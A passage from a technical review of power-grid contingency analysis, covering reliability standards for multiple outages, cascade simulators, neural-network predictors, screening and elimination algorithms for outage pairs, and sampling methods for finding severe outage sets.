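| P5 | A fault, and the failure of a protection component that has no backup | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | Loss of a line or transformer, readjustment, then loss of another | Yes |
| P7 | Loss of two circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |
| Extreme | For example, two separate lines lost before readjustment, or a whole substation | The standard sets no limit |

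In categories P0 to P7, the grid must remain stable, without cascading or uncontrolled islanding. For extreme events, the planner must study the consequences. If the study shows a cascade, the planner must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but the standard does not require anyone to use them.

The same two outages can therefore fall under different requirements. Suppose the town loses one line and the operator then limits its consumption to 100 MW. A second line fails, and the last one carries the 100 MW safely. This meets P6 even though 80 MW of the town's demand goes unserved. If both lines fail before the operator can act, the event is extreme and a blackout is allowed. If the two lines hang on the same towers, their joint loss falls under P7, and the plan must prevent a cascade, for instance by automatically disconnecting 80 MW immediately.

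By this classification, the Southwest blackout started with a P1 event. The Italian sequence was an extreme event because the second line failed before the operators had finished readjusting. If they had finished, it would count as P6. The Iberian collapse is harder to classify because it depended largely on the condition of the grid before the first large trip.

Planners may simulate only the combinations in these categories that they expect to have the most severe effects, as long as they record their reasons. The standard does not prescribe a method for finding these combinations, and a planner who relies on experience is likely to pick pairs that resemble past problems.

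### The European operating rules

The European system operation guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, covers how the grid is run rather than its long-term planning. It sorts contingencies into ordinary, exceptional and out-of-range. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or a single source or consumer of power. In an exceptional contingency, the failures share a cause.

Each operator has to test ordinary contingencies. It also has to test exceptional ones, such as the loss of two circuits on one tower in the same lightning strike, when weather or operating conditions make them much more likely or when their impact would be high. Operators do not have to test out-of-range contingencies, so two unrelated lines that fail in the same minute can black out a region even if every operator has followed the rules.

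The guideline sorts contingencies by probability and cause, neither of which is a reliable guide to severity. Two distant lines with no common cause of failure may still be each other's main alternative path. Another difficulty is that the two Italian lines failed 24 minutes apart, so they were two ordinary contingencies in succession rather than a simultaneous one. The guideline also exempts operators from the N-1 criterion while they prepare and carry out remedial actions, and Italy lost its second line during such an interval.

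### Why operators keep the N-1 rule

The N-1 rule is affordable. In the town drawing 180 MW, two 100 MW lines meet the demand when everything works, three make the supply N-1 secure, and a fourth would make the loss of any two harmless, so each step requires another line. On an existing grid, operators can instead leave more capacity unused, but then the grid can carry less power. After the 2003 blackout, the operators considered more contingencies and made more cautious assumptions, so they cut the permitted imports to Italy, significantly at off-peak hours.

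The N-1 rule's record also looks good. ENTSO-E describes the Iberian blackout as the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years. But the rule is not the only reason for this record. In 1993, automatic disconnection of load saved the isolated Italian grid after several lines had already failed, and no one knows how many dangerous pairs happened never to fail together.

The rule does not cover a failure that arrives when something else is already wrong. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found that the major blackouts it analysed followed a common pattern in which other factors, such as out-of-service equipment, made a trivial first event, such as a tree contact, worse. An N-1 test can account for the missing equipment if the operator knows about it and the model includes it. One lesson in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) is therefore to model voltages and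 contingencies properly, both in daily operation and in planning.

The rule's other advantage is speed. EPRI says that automatic control-room tools typically test contingencies every 5 or 10 minutes. The thousand processors could test all the single outages on the Polish model in about three seconds, but they need just over an hour for all the pairs, and the dispatch would have changed by then. To check pairs within ten minutes on such a computer, a control room has to rule out at least six out of every seven without simulating them.

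## Simulating what follows a set of outages

A search usually checks whether a combination of outages is dangerous by running it through a simulator. The double-outage formula gives the flows just after two lines fail, but not what happens next. An overloaded line may trip and overload others, or the failures may stop after one or two more trips, as Eppstein and Hines note of a small cascade in western North America on 3 July 1996. The later steps must be simulated to tell these cases apart.

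### One run of a cascade simulator

Eppstein and Hines built their simulator to try out a search method that shrinks large failing sets. One run goes as follows:

1. Compute the DC flows for a dispatch in which no single outage causes system failure.
2. Remove the branches in the contingency and find the islands.
3. Count the buses outside the largest island. If they make up at least 10% of all buses, stop and record a system failure.
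4. If the grid has just split, rebalance generation and load in each new island.
5. Recompute the DC flows. If no branch is over its limit, stop and record the contingency as harmless.
6. Work out from the overload timers which branch will trip next, and move the clock to that moment.
7. Remove that branch, find the islands again and return to step 3.

In the rebalancing in step 4, the generators first change their output as far as they can in the time since the last calculation. Suppose a region breaks away ten seconds after the last calculation with 500 MW of generation and 600 MW of load, and its generators can together add 2 MW a second. They reach 520 MW. The simulator then multiplies every load in the region by 520 ÷ 600, which cuts off 80 MW.

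If there is too much generation, the simulator switches off whole generators, smallest first, until no surplus remains. This can leave the region short of power. Suppose the region has 600 MW of generation and 500 MW of load, and the generators come down to 580 MW in the ten seconds, still 80 MW too much. If the two smallest produce 50 and 60 MW, the simulator switches off both, leaving 470 MW, and then has to cut off 30 MW of load. Eppstein and Hines reason that some generators would trip on a real grid too, because a surplus makes them spin too fast, but the smallest-first order is a guess.

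The timer on each branch adds up the overload over time. A branch trips when the total reaches 2.5 times its limit, which takes five seconds at 50% above the limit:

seconds until the trip = 2.5 ÷ (overload as a fraction of the limit)

Suppose lines A and B each have a limit of 100 MW, and A carries 150 MW while B carries 125 MW. Each line trips when its excess over the limit, added up over time, reaches 250 megawatt-seconds. A trips after 5 seconds, when B has accumulated 125 megawatt-seconds. If losing A raises B's flow to 175 MW, B trips about 1.7 seconds later. The accumulated total doesn't fall when an overload ends, so the simulation doesn't account for lines cooling down.

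The simulation of the town that draws 180 MW through three lines takes two rounds when lines 1 and 2 are out. Line 3 trips in the first round. In the second, the town is an island with no generation, so the simulator cuts off all its load.

### What counts as system failure

The simulator would still record this contingency as harmless if the town were a small part of the grid. On the Polish model, the 10% threshold is 239 buses, so blacking out a single town does not count as a system failure.

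Eppstein and Hines counted separated buses because they trusted that figure more than the megawatts lost. Once a grid has broken into islands, the load lost depends heavily on automatic controls and operators, which a simulator can only represent with simple rules like the ones above.

They checked the choice on pairs of outages in the Polish model. The share of separated buses fell into three clusters, with a gap at 15%. Every pair above the gap lost at least 1,727 MW, or 7% of the grid's load. They then lowered the threshold to 10% to be cautious. Only five pairs below the new threshold lost that much power. The two measures therefore agree well on this grid, although the megawatt figures came from the same simple rebalancing rules.

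A different criterion would produce a different list of dangerous pairs. Clarfeld and colleagues use a threshold of 5% of load, which would be 1,230 MW on the Polish grid. A pair that cut off 1,500 MW in one compact area could therefore count as dangerous under their criterion but not under that of Eppstein and Hines. The criterion also affects the amount of computation. A simulation that only tests whether the grid crosses the threshold can stop as soon as it does, but one that measures the size of the blackout must follow the cascade to its end.

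### What each kind of simulator can represent

Eppstein and Hines's simulator is quasi-steady-state, meaning it jumps from one settled state of the grid to the next and leaves out the swings in between. Simulators of this kind can use DC or AC equations. Dawson and Fan's search, for example, uses a steady-state AC model that doesn't simulate cascades. A dynamic simulator includes the swings by calculating how generator speeds, voltages and controls change from moment to moment.

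| Cause of failure | DC steady-state | AC steady-state | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Yes | Yes, including current due to reactive power | Yes, including brief peaks |
| Voltage collapse | No | Partly, because a missing solution is ambiguous | Yes |
| Instability, such as generators falling out of step | No | No | Yes |
| Protection errors | Only as an added rule or probability | Same, and can include relays that respond to voltage | Same, with the timing of each relay |
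| Operator action | Only as an assumed rule | Only as an assumed rule | Only as an assumed rule |

The choice between a steady-state and a dynamic simulator matters even for overloads. Suppose the flow on a line with a 100 MW limit swings up to 115 MW after an outage before settling at 95 MW. A steady-state simulator calculates only the final 95 MW and reports no overload, while a dynamic simulator can show a fast relay tripping the line at the peak.

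In *Robust Sequential Steady-State Analysis of Cascading Outages*, Pandey, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) address the ambiguity in the AC column with a method that can locate the part of the grid where no solution exists. The method also models automatic load shedding and frequency changes, which they criticise existing steady-state tools for ignoring. They used it to simulate whole cascades on a test case with more than 8,000 nodes.

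Dynamic simulators cover the most causes but need the most data. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) says that a detailed cascade model has thousands of state variables, such as the speed of each generator, and that its data inevitably contain errors. The protection settings in Iberia in 2025 are an example of such errors.

Modellers have to assume how operators will behave, because no set of equations can supply this, and their assumptions have been very different. OPA, an older DC cascade model, frequently changes the dispatch to bring flows back within their limits. Eppstein and Hines assume that operators can do little of this during a cascade. In *Identification and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Power Grids with Protective Actions*, Zhai, Xiao and Zhang (2019) let the cascade run to a chosen step and then apply the smallest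 change in generation and load that removes every overload.

### How far simulators agree

In *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) ran several simulators with different assumptions on the same standard test grid, RTS-96. They compared the demand lost, the number of lines that went out and the lines that each simulator marked as critical. The results followed common trends but also differed, and they concluded that the choice of simulator can change what an engineer recommends.

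Later comparisons gave similar results. *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021) simulated 1,200 double outages on RTS-96 in COSMIC, a dynamic simulator, and compared the results with those of four other models and historical records. The models' probability estimates differed more for medium and large blackouts, the events a search is meant to find, than for small ones. COSMIC's results largely followed the general trend, but only after the researchers had tuned the simulator for these experiments.

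Simulators may agree more on which of two dispatches is safer than on how safe each one is. *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) designed dispatches to make line failures less likely and checked them in a second simulator, AC-CFM. The dispatches also had a lower probability of losing an intermediate or large number of lines in AC-CFM. But the absolute probabilities from the two simulators were not directly comparable because the simulators rest on different assumptions.

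Much of this evidence concerns how often blackouts of each size occur, which is a weak test of a simulator used for a search. Two simulators could each find that 12 of 1,200 outage pairs cause a large blackout, yet have none of those 12 pairs in common. Ciapessoni and colleagues compared critical lines, which is closer to what is needed for a search.

Comparing simulations with real blackouts would be a better check, but few blackouts are available for comparison. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling* adds that a simulator tuned to reproduce one past blackout may be no better at predicting the next. Until a second simulator with different assumptions confirms that a pair of outages is dangerous, it is safer to treat the result as possibly specific to the first simulator.

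### Learned predictors

A second simulator adds to the computing time, which is already the main obstacle for large searches. Several research groups have therefore trained neural networks to predict the outcome of a cascade without simulating all of it. At best, such a network reproduces the results of the simulator that generated its training data. If that simulator used a DC model, the training data contain no examples of voltage collapse.

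Most of these predictors are graph neural networks, which treat the grid as a set of nodes joined by links. In the simplest version, the nodes are buses and the links are branches. Each node starts with a list of numbers, such as its load and voltage. Each layer of the network updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours, so after three layers they reflect conditions up to three steps away. A final stage uses these numbers to predict, for example, the probability that a given branch will trip. Training adjusts the weights in these calculations until the predictions match thousands of simulated cascades. Every node uses the same weights, so the network can run on a grid it wasn't trained on, but it may not be accurate there.

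In *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids*, Sevak, Jadhav and Bui (2026) used AC equations to simulate 20,000 cascades on each of two grids, one with 24 buses and one with 118. On the larger grid, nine in ten cascades began with two or more outages. Their neural network predicts which branches trip, which buses lose supply and how much load is lost. During training, they penalised it when its internal estimates of power did not balance at each bus.

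Precision is the share of flagged branches that really trip, and recall is the share of tripping branches that the network flags. Averaged over all levels of recall, the network's precision was 0.991 on the 118-bus grid and 0.868 on the 24-bus grid, where 1 is perfect. Its predictions explained 95% of the variation in lost load on the larger grid and 71% on the smaller. A prediction took about 5 milliseconds, and the simulation took 100 to 400 times as long. At 5 milliseconds each, all 4.2 million pairs in the Polish model would take under six hours instead of 49 days, although a network for such a large grid would probably be slower.

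The high score on the 118-bus grid partly reflects an easy test. A simple network that received no information about neighbouring buses or branches scored 0.946 there. No cascade on that grid went beyond two rounds, and the inputs seem to include each branch's loading after the first outages. In this simulator, any branch above 120% of its limit trips immediately, so the network could predict many of the trips directly from those loadings. A search would also have to solve one power flow per combination to produce those inputs, which would reduce the time saved.

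Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, combined a graph network with a language model, LLaMA-3-8B, which receives the line flows as text. They simulated 30,000 DC cascades on a 118-bus grid and 30,000 on a 300-bus grid, each starting with two line failures. The combined model takes the first four steps of a cascade as input and predicts which of four size classes the cascade will reach. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 on the smaller grid and 0.92 on the larger. A random forest, a much simpler method, also scored 0.94 on the smaller grid but only 0.79 on the larger. Biswas and Naeini report no speed-up, and a search that used their model would still have to simulate the first four steps of every cascade.

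### Unseen grids and rare severe cases

A predictor that needs tens of thousands of new simulations for every change to the grid saves little time. Sevak and colleagues trained and tested their network on each grid separately, so their results do not show whether a network trained on one grid would work on another. They also tried the design on data from a different simulator, but trained it from scratch on those data.

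Biswas and Naeini tested on an unseen grid by training only on labelled cascades from the 118-bus grid and then classifying cascades on the 300-bus grid. The graph network alone classified 56% correctly and the combined model 72%, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common class. With 1,000 labelled cascades from the 300-bus grid, the combined model reached 83%.

Zhou, Li and Lu (2026), in *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, had more success with an easier task. They trained one network on DC cascades from Portugal, Germany and France and used it without retraining on six other grid models, including Spain and Great Britain. The top 10% of lines in its ranking scored about twice as high on their measure of vulnerability as the lines chosen by either of two standard formulas. But the network takes about 30 to 100 finished cascades from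 each new grid as input, so it can help interpret simulations, not replace them. Its perfect classification score also means little, because the input already contains the answer.

A search most needs to get severe cases right. On the 300-bus grid, fewer than 5% of the cascades took out more than 60% of the lines, and Biswas and Naeini's model missed about a fifth of these after four steps and a tenth after eight. Their results on the unseen grid are overall scores, which could hide a much higher miss rate for the largest cascades.

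Dangerous outages are far more common in all of these test sets than dangerous pairs are on a real grid. Sevak and colleagues kept only outages that left some branch heavily loaded, and 16% of their 118-bus scenarios lost more than 5% of the load. In the 118-bus data of Biswas and Naeini, 88% of the cascades took out more than a tenth of the lines. By contrast, about one pair in 12,500 causes system failure on the Polish model.

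This difference affects how useful a predictor with a good score is. If a predictor caught 97% of the failing pairs on the Polish model and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 326 of the 336 failing pairs and about 42,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs would be dangerous. Simulating all the flagged pairs at one second each would take about 12 hours, which is practical. The other ten failing pairs would go undetected because they would never be simulated.

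### How a search exploits prediction errors

A search makes prediction errors worse because it picks out extreme predictions. Suppose a predictor's errors in lost load follow a bell curve and are usually about 1% of the grid's total load. Over 4.2 million pairs, the largest overestimate would be around 5%. A pair that causes no lost load could then appear to meet the 5% criterion for a blackout and rank above pairs that really cause losses of 3 or 4%. A search that repeatedly alters a combination to raise its predicted severity can make errors even worse, because it may move towards combinations that the training data did not cover.

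Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, show that a predictor with a low average error can still be badly wrong about the most important action. They used a predictor to choose remedies after an outage on a 14-bus grid. Its average error in line loading five steps ahead was 0.037, where 1 is a line's limit. In one decision, it predicted peak loadings between 1.73 and 1.77 for all eight actions it compared. In the simulator, seven of the actions gave a peak loading of 1.76, while the eighth, reconnecting a line, gave 0.87. The predictor ranked reconnection first, but by only 0.014, so a slightly different error would have put another action ahead of the only one that prevented the cascade.

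The controller that used the predictor to compare actions let the grid fail in 12.2% of 90 test episodes, against 11.1% for one that used the simulator. This is a good result, but the predictor compared only a few actions at a time, and the controller received the grid's true state after each action and could correct its course. In a search over millions of combinations, the predictor's errors go uncorrected unless someone runs the combinations it finds through the simulator.

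Rerunning the flagged combinations in the full simulator removes the false alarms. If the training data came from a DC model, a further run in an AC or dynamic simulator can show whether the danger depends on the DC approximation. These reruns don't find dangerous combinations that the predictor rated harmless, so a careful search also includes simulating a random sample of the combinations rated harmless. The sample has to be very large. Even if 10,000 randomly chosen pairs rated harmless all turned out to be harmless, up to about 1,250 dangerous pairs could remain among the 4.15 million, at the 95% confidence level.

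## Ranking and ruling out pairs of outages

Engineers were predicting which outages would be dangerous long before they used neural networks to do it. One method scores every pair of outages with a quick formula and simulates only the pairs with the highest scores, so it can miss dangerous pairs. Another method discards a pair only after proving that it can't overload a line.

### Performance indices

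A performance index is a single number for how heavily loaded the grid is after an outage. Thacker traces such ranking methods back to the 1970s and 1980s. Eppstein and Hines used the double-outage formula to calculate an index for each pair:

index = sum over all branches of weight × (flow after both outages ÷ limit)²

They weighted each branch by its share of the total flow before the outages, which worked better than equal weights. They screened pairs by how much the index changed.

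Adding up the squared loadings of all the branches can hide a serious overload. Suppose one pair of outages leaves ten equally weighted lines at 90% of their limits, and another leaves one line at 130% and nine at 50%. The first pair scores 8.1 and the second 3.9, although only the second puts a line over its limit. Raising the loadings to the eighth power instead would rank the second pair first, at 8.2 against 4.3, but the score would then give little weight to heavy loading spread across the whole grid.

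Eppstein and Hines tested the index on their Polish model, whose 336 failing pairs they already knew from a search that shrinks large failing sets. They also tested a simpler screen that keeps every pair for which the formula predicts an overload. The index figures in the table are approximate because the paper gives them as percentages.

| Screen | Pairs left to simulate | Failing pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
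| None | 4,191,960 | 336 |
| Predicted overload | 186,428 | 220 |
| Index change above 0.001 | about 377,000 | about 323 |
| Index change above 0.01 | about 4,000 | about 195 |

Only about one in 850 of the pairs with a predicted overload caused a system failure, because most overloads end after a few more trips. The screen still cuts simulation time. At one second per simulation, the 186,428 pairs it keeps take about 52 hours, while simulating every pair would take 49 days.

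This screen missed 116 failing pairs, all of which split the network. If it had kept every pair that splits the network as well as the predicted overloads, it would have caught every failing pair on this grid, but its list would have been longer.

At the lower threshold, the index missed only 4% of the failing pairs. It must have given some score to the pairs that split the network, but the paper does not explain how. At the higher threshold, the list is short enough to simulate in little more than an hour, but it omits 42% of the failing pairs.

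Ignoring lightly loaded branches would also save time, but it would miss many failing combinations. A lightly loaded branch can be the main backup for a heavily loaded one, as in Thacker's four-bus example, even though losing it moves little power. On the Polish model, where the median flow is 18.7 MW, dropping every branch that carries less than 50 MW would remove more than half of the branches. It would also miss 12% of the failing pairs and, among the larger failing sets that Eppstein and Hines found, 49% of the triples, 62% of the sets of four and 83% of the sets of five.

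### Elimination by bounds

Turitsyn and Kaplunovich avoid such misses by ruling out pairs instead of ranking them. They rewrite the double-outage formula so that the loss of lines x and y overloads line z when

A(x,y) × B(x,z) + A(y,x) × B(y,z) > 1

Here B(x,z) is the share of line z's spare capacity that losing x alone would use up. A(x,y) is the factor by which losing y as well changes that effect. In the town that draws 300 MW through three lines, the last line has 120 MW to spare, and each outage alone would use 50 MW of it, or 42%. Both factors are 2, so the two outages together would use 167% of the spare capacity and overload the line. Most pairs are weakly coupled, so their factors are close to 1.

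Checking this condition for every pair and every remaining line of a 3,269-line grid would take about 17 billion calculations. The algorithm avoids most of them by using the largest possible value of each term:

1. For each outage, find the largest share of spare capacity that it uses up on any line.
2. For each pair, multiply the two largest shares by their factors and add them. If the total is at most one, no line can be overloaded, so discard the pair.
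3. For each outage and each line, add the most that this outage could contribute to the line to the most that any other outage could. If the total is at most one, cross off this combination of outage and line.
4. Find the largest shares again, using only the combinations that are left, and return to step 2. Stop when the list of pairs no longer shrinks.

For example, suppose all the factors are one, and losing line 1 uses up at most 70% of the spare capacity on any line, while losing line 2 uses up at most 50%. The total is 120%, so the pair stays on the list. But the 70% is on line 8 and the 50% is on line 9, so the total may overstate the effect on any one line. If no other outage uses more than 20% of line 8's spare capacity, step 3 crosses off the combination of line 1's outage and line 8. If the next-largest share for line 1's outage is 30%, the total falls to 80%, and the algorithm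 discards the pair without calculating its exact effect on any line.

Turitsyn and Kaplunovich tested this on a different version of the Polish grid, with 2,737 buses and 3,269 lines. They then applied the idea to pairs of generators in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (Kaplunovich and Turitsyn, 2013), assuming that the other generators make up the lost power in proportion to their own output. In both tests, they also checked every pair directly to find which ones cause an overload.

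| | Pairs of lines | Pairs of generators |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,341,546 | 20,706 |
| After one round | 17,928 | 189 |
| After two rounds | 6,128 | 114 |
| After further rounds | 5,750 | 114 |
| Pairs that really cause an overload | 524 | 89 |

The lists kept every pair that causes an overload. After two rounds, 6,128 line pairs remained, and about one in 12 of them caused an overload. Simulating a full cascade for each remaining pair would take less than two hours at one second per pair. MIT News reports that the elimination took ten minutes on a laptop. The researchers tested only for overloads, and most of the remaining pairs don't cause one, so MIT News overstates the result when it describes these pairs as likely to cascade into large blackouts.

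The method works so well because the grid has spare capacity. When Kaplunovich and Turitsyn raised all demand and generation by 10%, 5,492 generator pairs, more than a quarter of the total, caused an overload, and the first round left 6,270 candidates. Most of the dangerous pairs overloaded the same line, which was already close to its limit. When they set that line aside to check separately, only 29 candidates remained for all the other lines. They note that there is no mathematical limit on how many harmless pairs the method may leave on the list.

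### What the guarantee covers

The elimination guarantees that no discarded pair overloads a line in the DC model. This guarantee holds for one dispatch and one level of demand, so an operator has to repeat the elimination when either changes.

In a DC simulator where lines trip only on overload, such as that of Eppstein and Hines, a pair of outages that overloads nothing and leaves the grid connected can't start a cascade, because the simulator would stop at its first check. On a real grid, the same pair could still start one if an incorrectly set relay trips or the voltage collapses.

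Turitsyn and Kaplunovich's algorithm does not test pairs of outages that split the network. It sets their factors to zero, which removes them from the list. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich justify this by noting that only a few pairs in their model split the network and that each of these isolated a single bus. But pairs that split the network made up a third of the failing pairs that Eppstein and Hines found, so a user of the algorithm needs a separate check for them.

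The test grid was not N-1 secure either. Twenty-seven single outages each overloaded at least one line, giving 37 combinations of outage and overloaded line. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich set these combinations aside before looking for pairs. Otherwise nearly every pair that included one of the 27 outages, about 88,000 pairs, would have counted as dangerous. An operator would have to fix these overloads first, for instance by changing the dispatch, and this would change the flows and therefore the list of dangerous pairs.

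The same effect may explain why Eppstein and Hines counted 186,428 overload pairs on one Polish model, while Turitsyn and Kaplunovich counted only 524 on another. Eppstein and Hines's grid was N-1 secure only in the looser sense, so single outages could still overload a line. If 65 branches each caused an overload when they failed alone, about 186,000 pairs would include at least one of them. A count of overload pairs therefore means little unless it excludes overloads caused by a single outage.

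### Finding the worst pair for each line

Many pairs on such a list may overload the same line, and a planner protecting that line mainly needs the worst pair. Thacker therefore looks for the smallest set of pairs that includes the worst case for every limit that some pair can break. If pairs can overload 40 lines, each in one direction, the planner needs at most 40 pairs for a given dispatch.

For each line, the search scores every outage by adding its separate effect on the line to an allowance for interaction with a weakly coupled partner. For a weakly coupled pair, the line's present flow plus both scores is a ceiling on the flow after both outages. Strongly coupled pairs get their own ceilings. The search calculates exact flows for pairs from the highest ceiling down, and stops when the next ceiling is below either the line's limit or the worst flow found so far.

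Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 60 MW, and four outages have scores of 25, 18, 10 and 5 MW. The highest ceiling is 60 + 25 + 18 = 103 MW, so the search calculates that pair exactly. The next highest is 60 + 25 + 10 = 95 MW, which is within the limit, so the search can skip the other five pairs.

On public test systems of up to 2,869 buses, Thacker found the same worst cases as an exhaustive calculation, with 130 to 3,800 times fewer exact calculations. The search also covers voltage limits, using a linear model that includes voltage amplitudes, and needed 170 to 23,700 times fewer exact calculations for these. This only partly closes a gap in the earlier method, because the guarantee holds for the linear model and not for the full AC equations. The search also skips pairs that split the network.

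### Testing every pair

On a smaller grid, a large computer can test every outage alone and every pair of outages. Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues (2025) did this in *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* for a 118-bus test system with 175 lines, 11 transformers and 53 generators. The 57,122 scenarios they ran included each pair in both orders.

They ran an AC optimal power flow for each scenario, which searches for a new dispatch that keeps the grid within its limits. They then checked whether small disturbances would die out or grow into oscillations, and whether the grid had split. A scenario was severe if it failed any of these checks. Each scenario took about 30 seconds, and the whole study took about five hours on 384 processor cores.

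They classified 5,629 scenarios, or 9.85%, as severe. About 1,390 scenarios produced numerical errors or no solution, mostly because the bus that balances the calculation was cut off or inside an island. If all of these were classified as severe, up to a quarter of the severe cases may reflect the choice of balancing bus rather than a real danger.

Many of the severe pairs also contain an outage that is severe on its own. Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues gave each component a risk score by adding up the assumed frequencies of the severe scenarios that include it. Seven lines scored about 1.47, and the highest possible score for a line under the assumed failure rates is 1.472. A line reaches that maximum only if losing it alone is severe and every pair that includes it is severe in both orders. Scenarios with at least one of these seven lines would then make up about 3,300 of the 5,629 severe scenarios.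 A single-outage test with the same criteria would have caught all seven lines, although the paper presents the ranking as a way to find components that such tests overlook.

The optimal power flow also makes the test lenient about overloads, because a pair passes if some acceptable dispatch exists, even if lines would trip before the generators could reach it. In the Italian blackout, for example, an acceptable dispatch existed after the first line failed. The optimal power flow test is closer to a test of whether operators could recover from two outages than of whether the outages would start a cascade.

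The same computer would need more than two weeks to test each pair in the Polish model once, even if each test took no longer than on the 118-bus grid. Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues want results within 15 minutes so that control rooms can use them. The tests are independent, so 20 times as many cores would cut the five hours to 15 minutes. Testing each pair in only one order would halve the work, because the final network is the same either way.

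### Pairs that split the network

The network map alone is enough to find the pairs that elimination leaves out. A cut is a set of branches whose loss separates part of the network from the rest. In *A Min-Cut Approach for Contingency Analysis*, Yoginath, Alam and colleagues search for two-branch cuts that separate a bus from the generators.

The program first joins all the generators to one imaginary source and finds the branches whose loss alone would split the network. It gives these branches a very high weight so that later searches avoid them, and gives all other branches a weight of one. For each bus, it then looks for the cut with the lowest total weight between the source and that bus. When it finds a cut of two branches, it raises their weights to 1.5 so that the next search favors a different cut. It restores the original weights before moving to a new bus, because the raised weights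 could hide some cuts.

On a real utility's grid with 20,938 branches that could fail, the method reduced 219,189,453 pairs to 17,045. This took 6.5 hours on 16 processor cores and 1.1 hours on 128. The result depends only on which branches are in service, so an operator can keep using it when demand or dispatch changes, until a branch goes into or out of service.

Yoginath and colleagues claim that their method finds every such pair. They support this with small examples, including a 14-bus grid that has six such pairs, but don't give a general proof. A simpler method is guaranteed to produce a complete list. It removes each branch in turn, then uses a standard algorithm to find every other branch whose loss would split the remaining grid.

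They acknowledge that the search is incomplete for larger sets. After finding the pairs, it gives their branches a very high weight too, so it misses any set of three that shares a branch with one of the pairs. On the 14-bus grid, for instance, losing all three of bus 13's branches would isolate the bus, but the search misses this set because one of the branches also belongs to a pair that isolates bus 14. On the utility's grid, the search found 417 sets of three, but the number it missed is unknown.

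The 17,045 pairs still need simulation because some cuts may do little harm. Isolating one small bus causes a local outage, but isolating a large generator can overload lines far away. The list omits pairs that cause overloads while the grid stays connected.

### Sampling with a coverage guarantee

All these methods have trouble with larger sets of outages, because even a quick check of each combination takes too long when there are trillions. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, published in February 2026, trains a neural network to generate sets of outages that are likely to be severe for the grid's current state, without going through the combinations. An operator then tests only these sets with an AC power flow.

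Training and use go as follows:

1. Vary the demand and generation to create many states of the grid. For each state, run an AC power flow for the intact grid and for every single outage.
2. Train a graph neural network on these results to predict severity.
3. Draw random sets of several outages, keep those with the highest predicted severity, and run an AC power flow on each to obtain its actual severity.
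4. Train a diffusion model on these sets. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Here each example is a list of components marked as in or out of service.
5. For a new state, generate candidate sets, using the graph network to steer each step towards higher predicted severity. Remove the k components with the highest values in the result, and exclude sets that break the feasibility rules, for instance by splitting the network.
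6. Run an AC power flow on every candidate.

The graph network in step 2 learns only from single outages, so its training data contain no interactions between outages. Little in that data would lead it to rate a pair as dangerous if each outage is harmless alone, as in the three-line town. If the network leaves such pairs out in step 3, the diffusion model never learns to generate them.

The paper offers a tunable guarantee. Suppose each generated set has a probability p of being severe, independently of the others. The chance that none of B sets is severe is then (1 − p) raised to the power B. To keep this chance below a chosen level, the operator needs

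B ≥ log(accepted chance of a miss) ÷ log(1 − p)

If p is 5% and the operator accepts a 1% chance, 90 power flows are enough. The operator doesn't know p, so the method uses a cautious estimate from earlier test states. This works only if the current state resembles those states, because p could be much lower on a day with unusual flows.

Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the chance of finding no severe set, not the share of severe sets that the method misses. If a grid has 1,000 severe sets and the model keeps generating the same one, the method meets the guarantee but finds only 0.1% of them. An operator needs to know the coverage, which the paper defines as the share of severe sets on the list, but the formula doesn't provide it.

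A theorem in the paper is meant to give a stronger result. It assumes that the distribution of generated sets is close to the true one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of at most ε. Under this assumption, the model generates sets from the most severe fraction δ with a probability of at least δ − √(ε/2). For the most severe 1%, this bound is above zero only if ε is below 0.0002, and the paper reports no estimate of ε. The assumption also fits poorly with a model trained on severe sets and steered towards them, since its output should differ greatly from the distribution of ordinary outages.

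The theorem's second part, about how many of the generated sets are severe, appears to be wrong. Suppose the model matches the true distribution perfectly (ε = 0) and severe means the worst 10%. On average, 10% of the generated sets will then be severe, but for 10,000 sets the theorem gives a chance of more than 99% that at least 90% will be. The error seems to come from misapplying a standard inequality that limits how far a count can fall below its average. The proof uses the total number of generated sets in place of that average.

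The experiments better support using the method to find some severe sets quickly. They used test grids of 14, 39, 57 and 118 buses, with up to 15 outages at once on the largest. Across the four grids, the AC power flow found a solution for 87% of the generated sets, and 90% of those were in the high-severity range. On the 118-bus grid, the 50 most severe generated sets for each state had an average severity of about 430, compared with 250 for random sampling with the same number of power flows.

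Severity here is the largest change in flow on any line plus the largest deviation in voltage from normal. Flow changes are in the hundreds and voltage deviations are fractions of one, so voltage hardly affects the score unless the power flow has no solution. A large change in flow also doesn't necessarily cause an overload. Moving 300 MW onto a line with 500 MW to spare scores higher than moving 50 MW onto a line already at its limit.

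According to the paper, its generator takes about half a second to search for sets of six outages on the 39-bus grid, while an exhaustive search takes 197 minutes, almost 22,000 times as long. But the generator tests a fixed number of candidates, so it can miss severe sets that an exhaustive search would find. For pairs on the same grid, an exhaustive search takes less than three seconds.

None of the experiments measures what share of the severe sets the method finds. This would be easy to do on the 14-bus grid. It has 20 branches, so there are only 6,175 sets of two to four outages, and all of them could be tested and the results compared with the generated list.

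## Optimising for the worst combination

An optimiser can find the most damaging set of outages without simulating every set. On small grids, it can also prove that no other set of the same size does more damage. It models the problem as a contest between an attacker, who removes components, and an operator, who limits the damage. The same calculation can find the worst set of lines that a storm could bring down, with the storm as the attacker.

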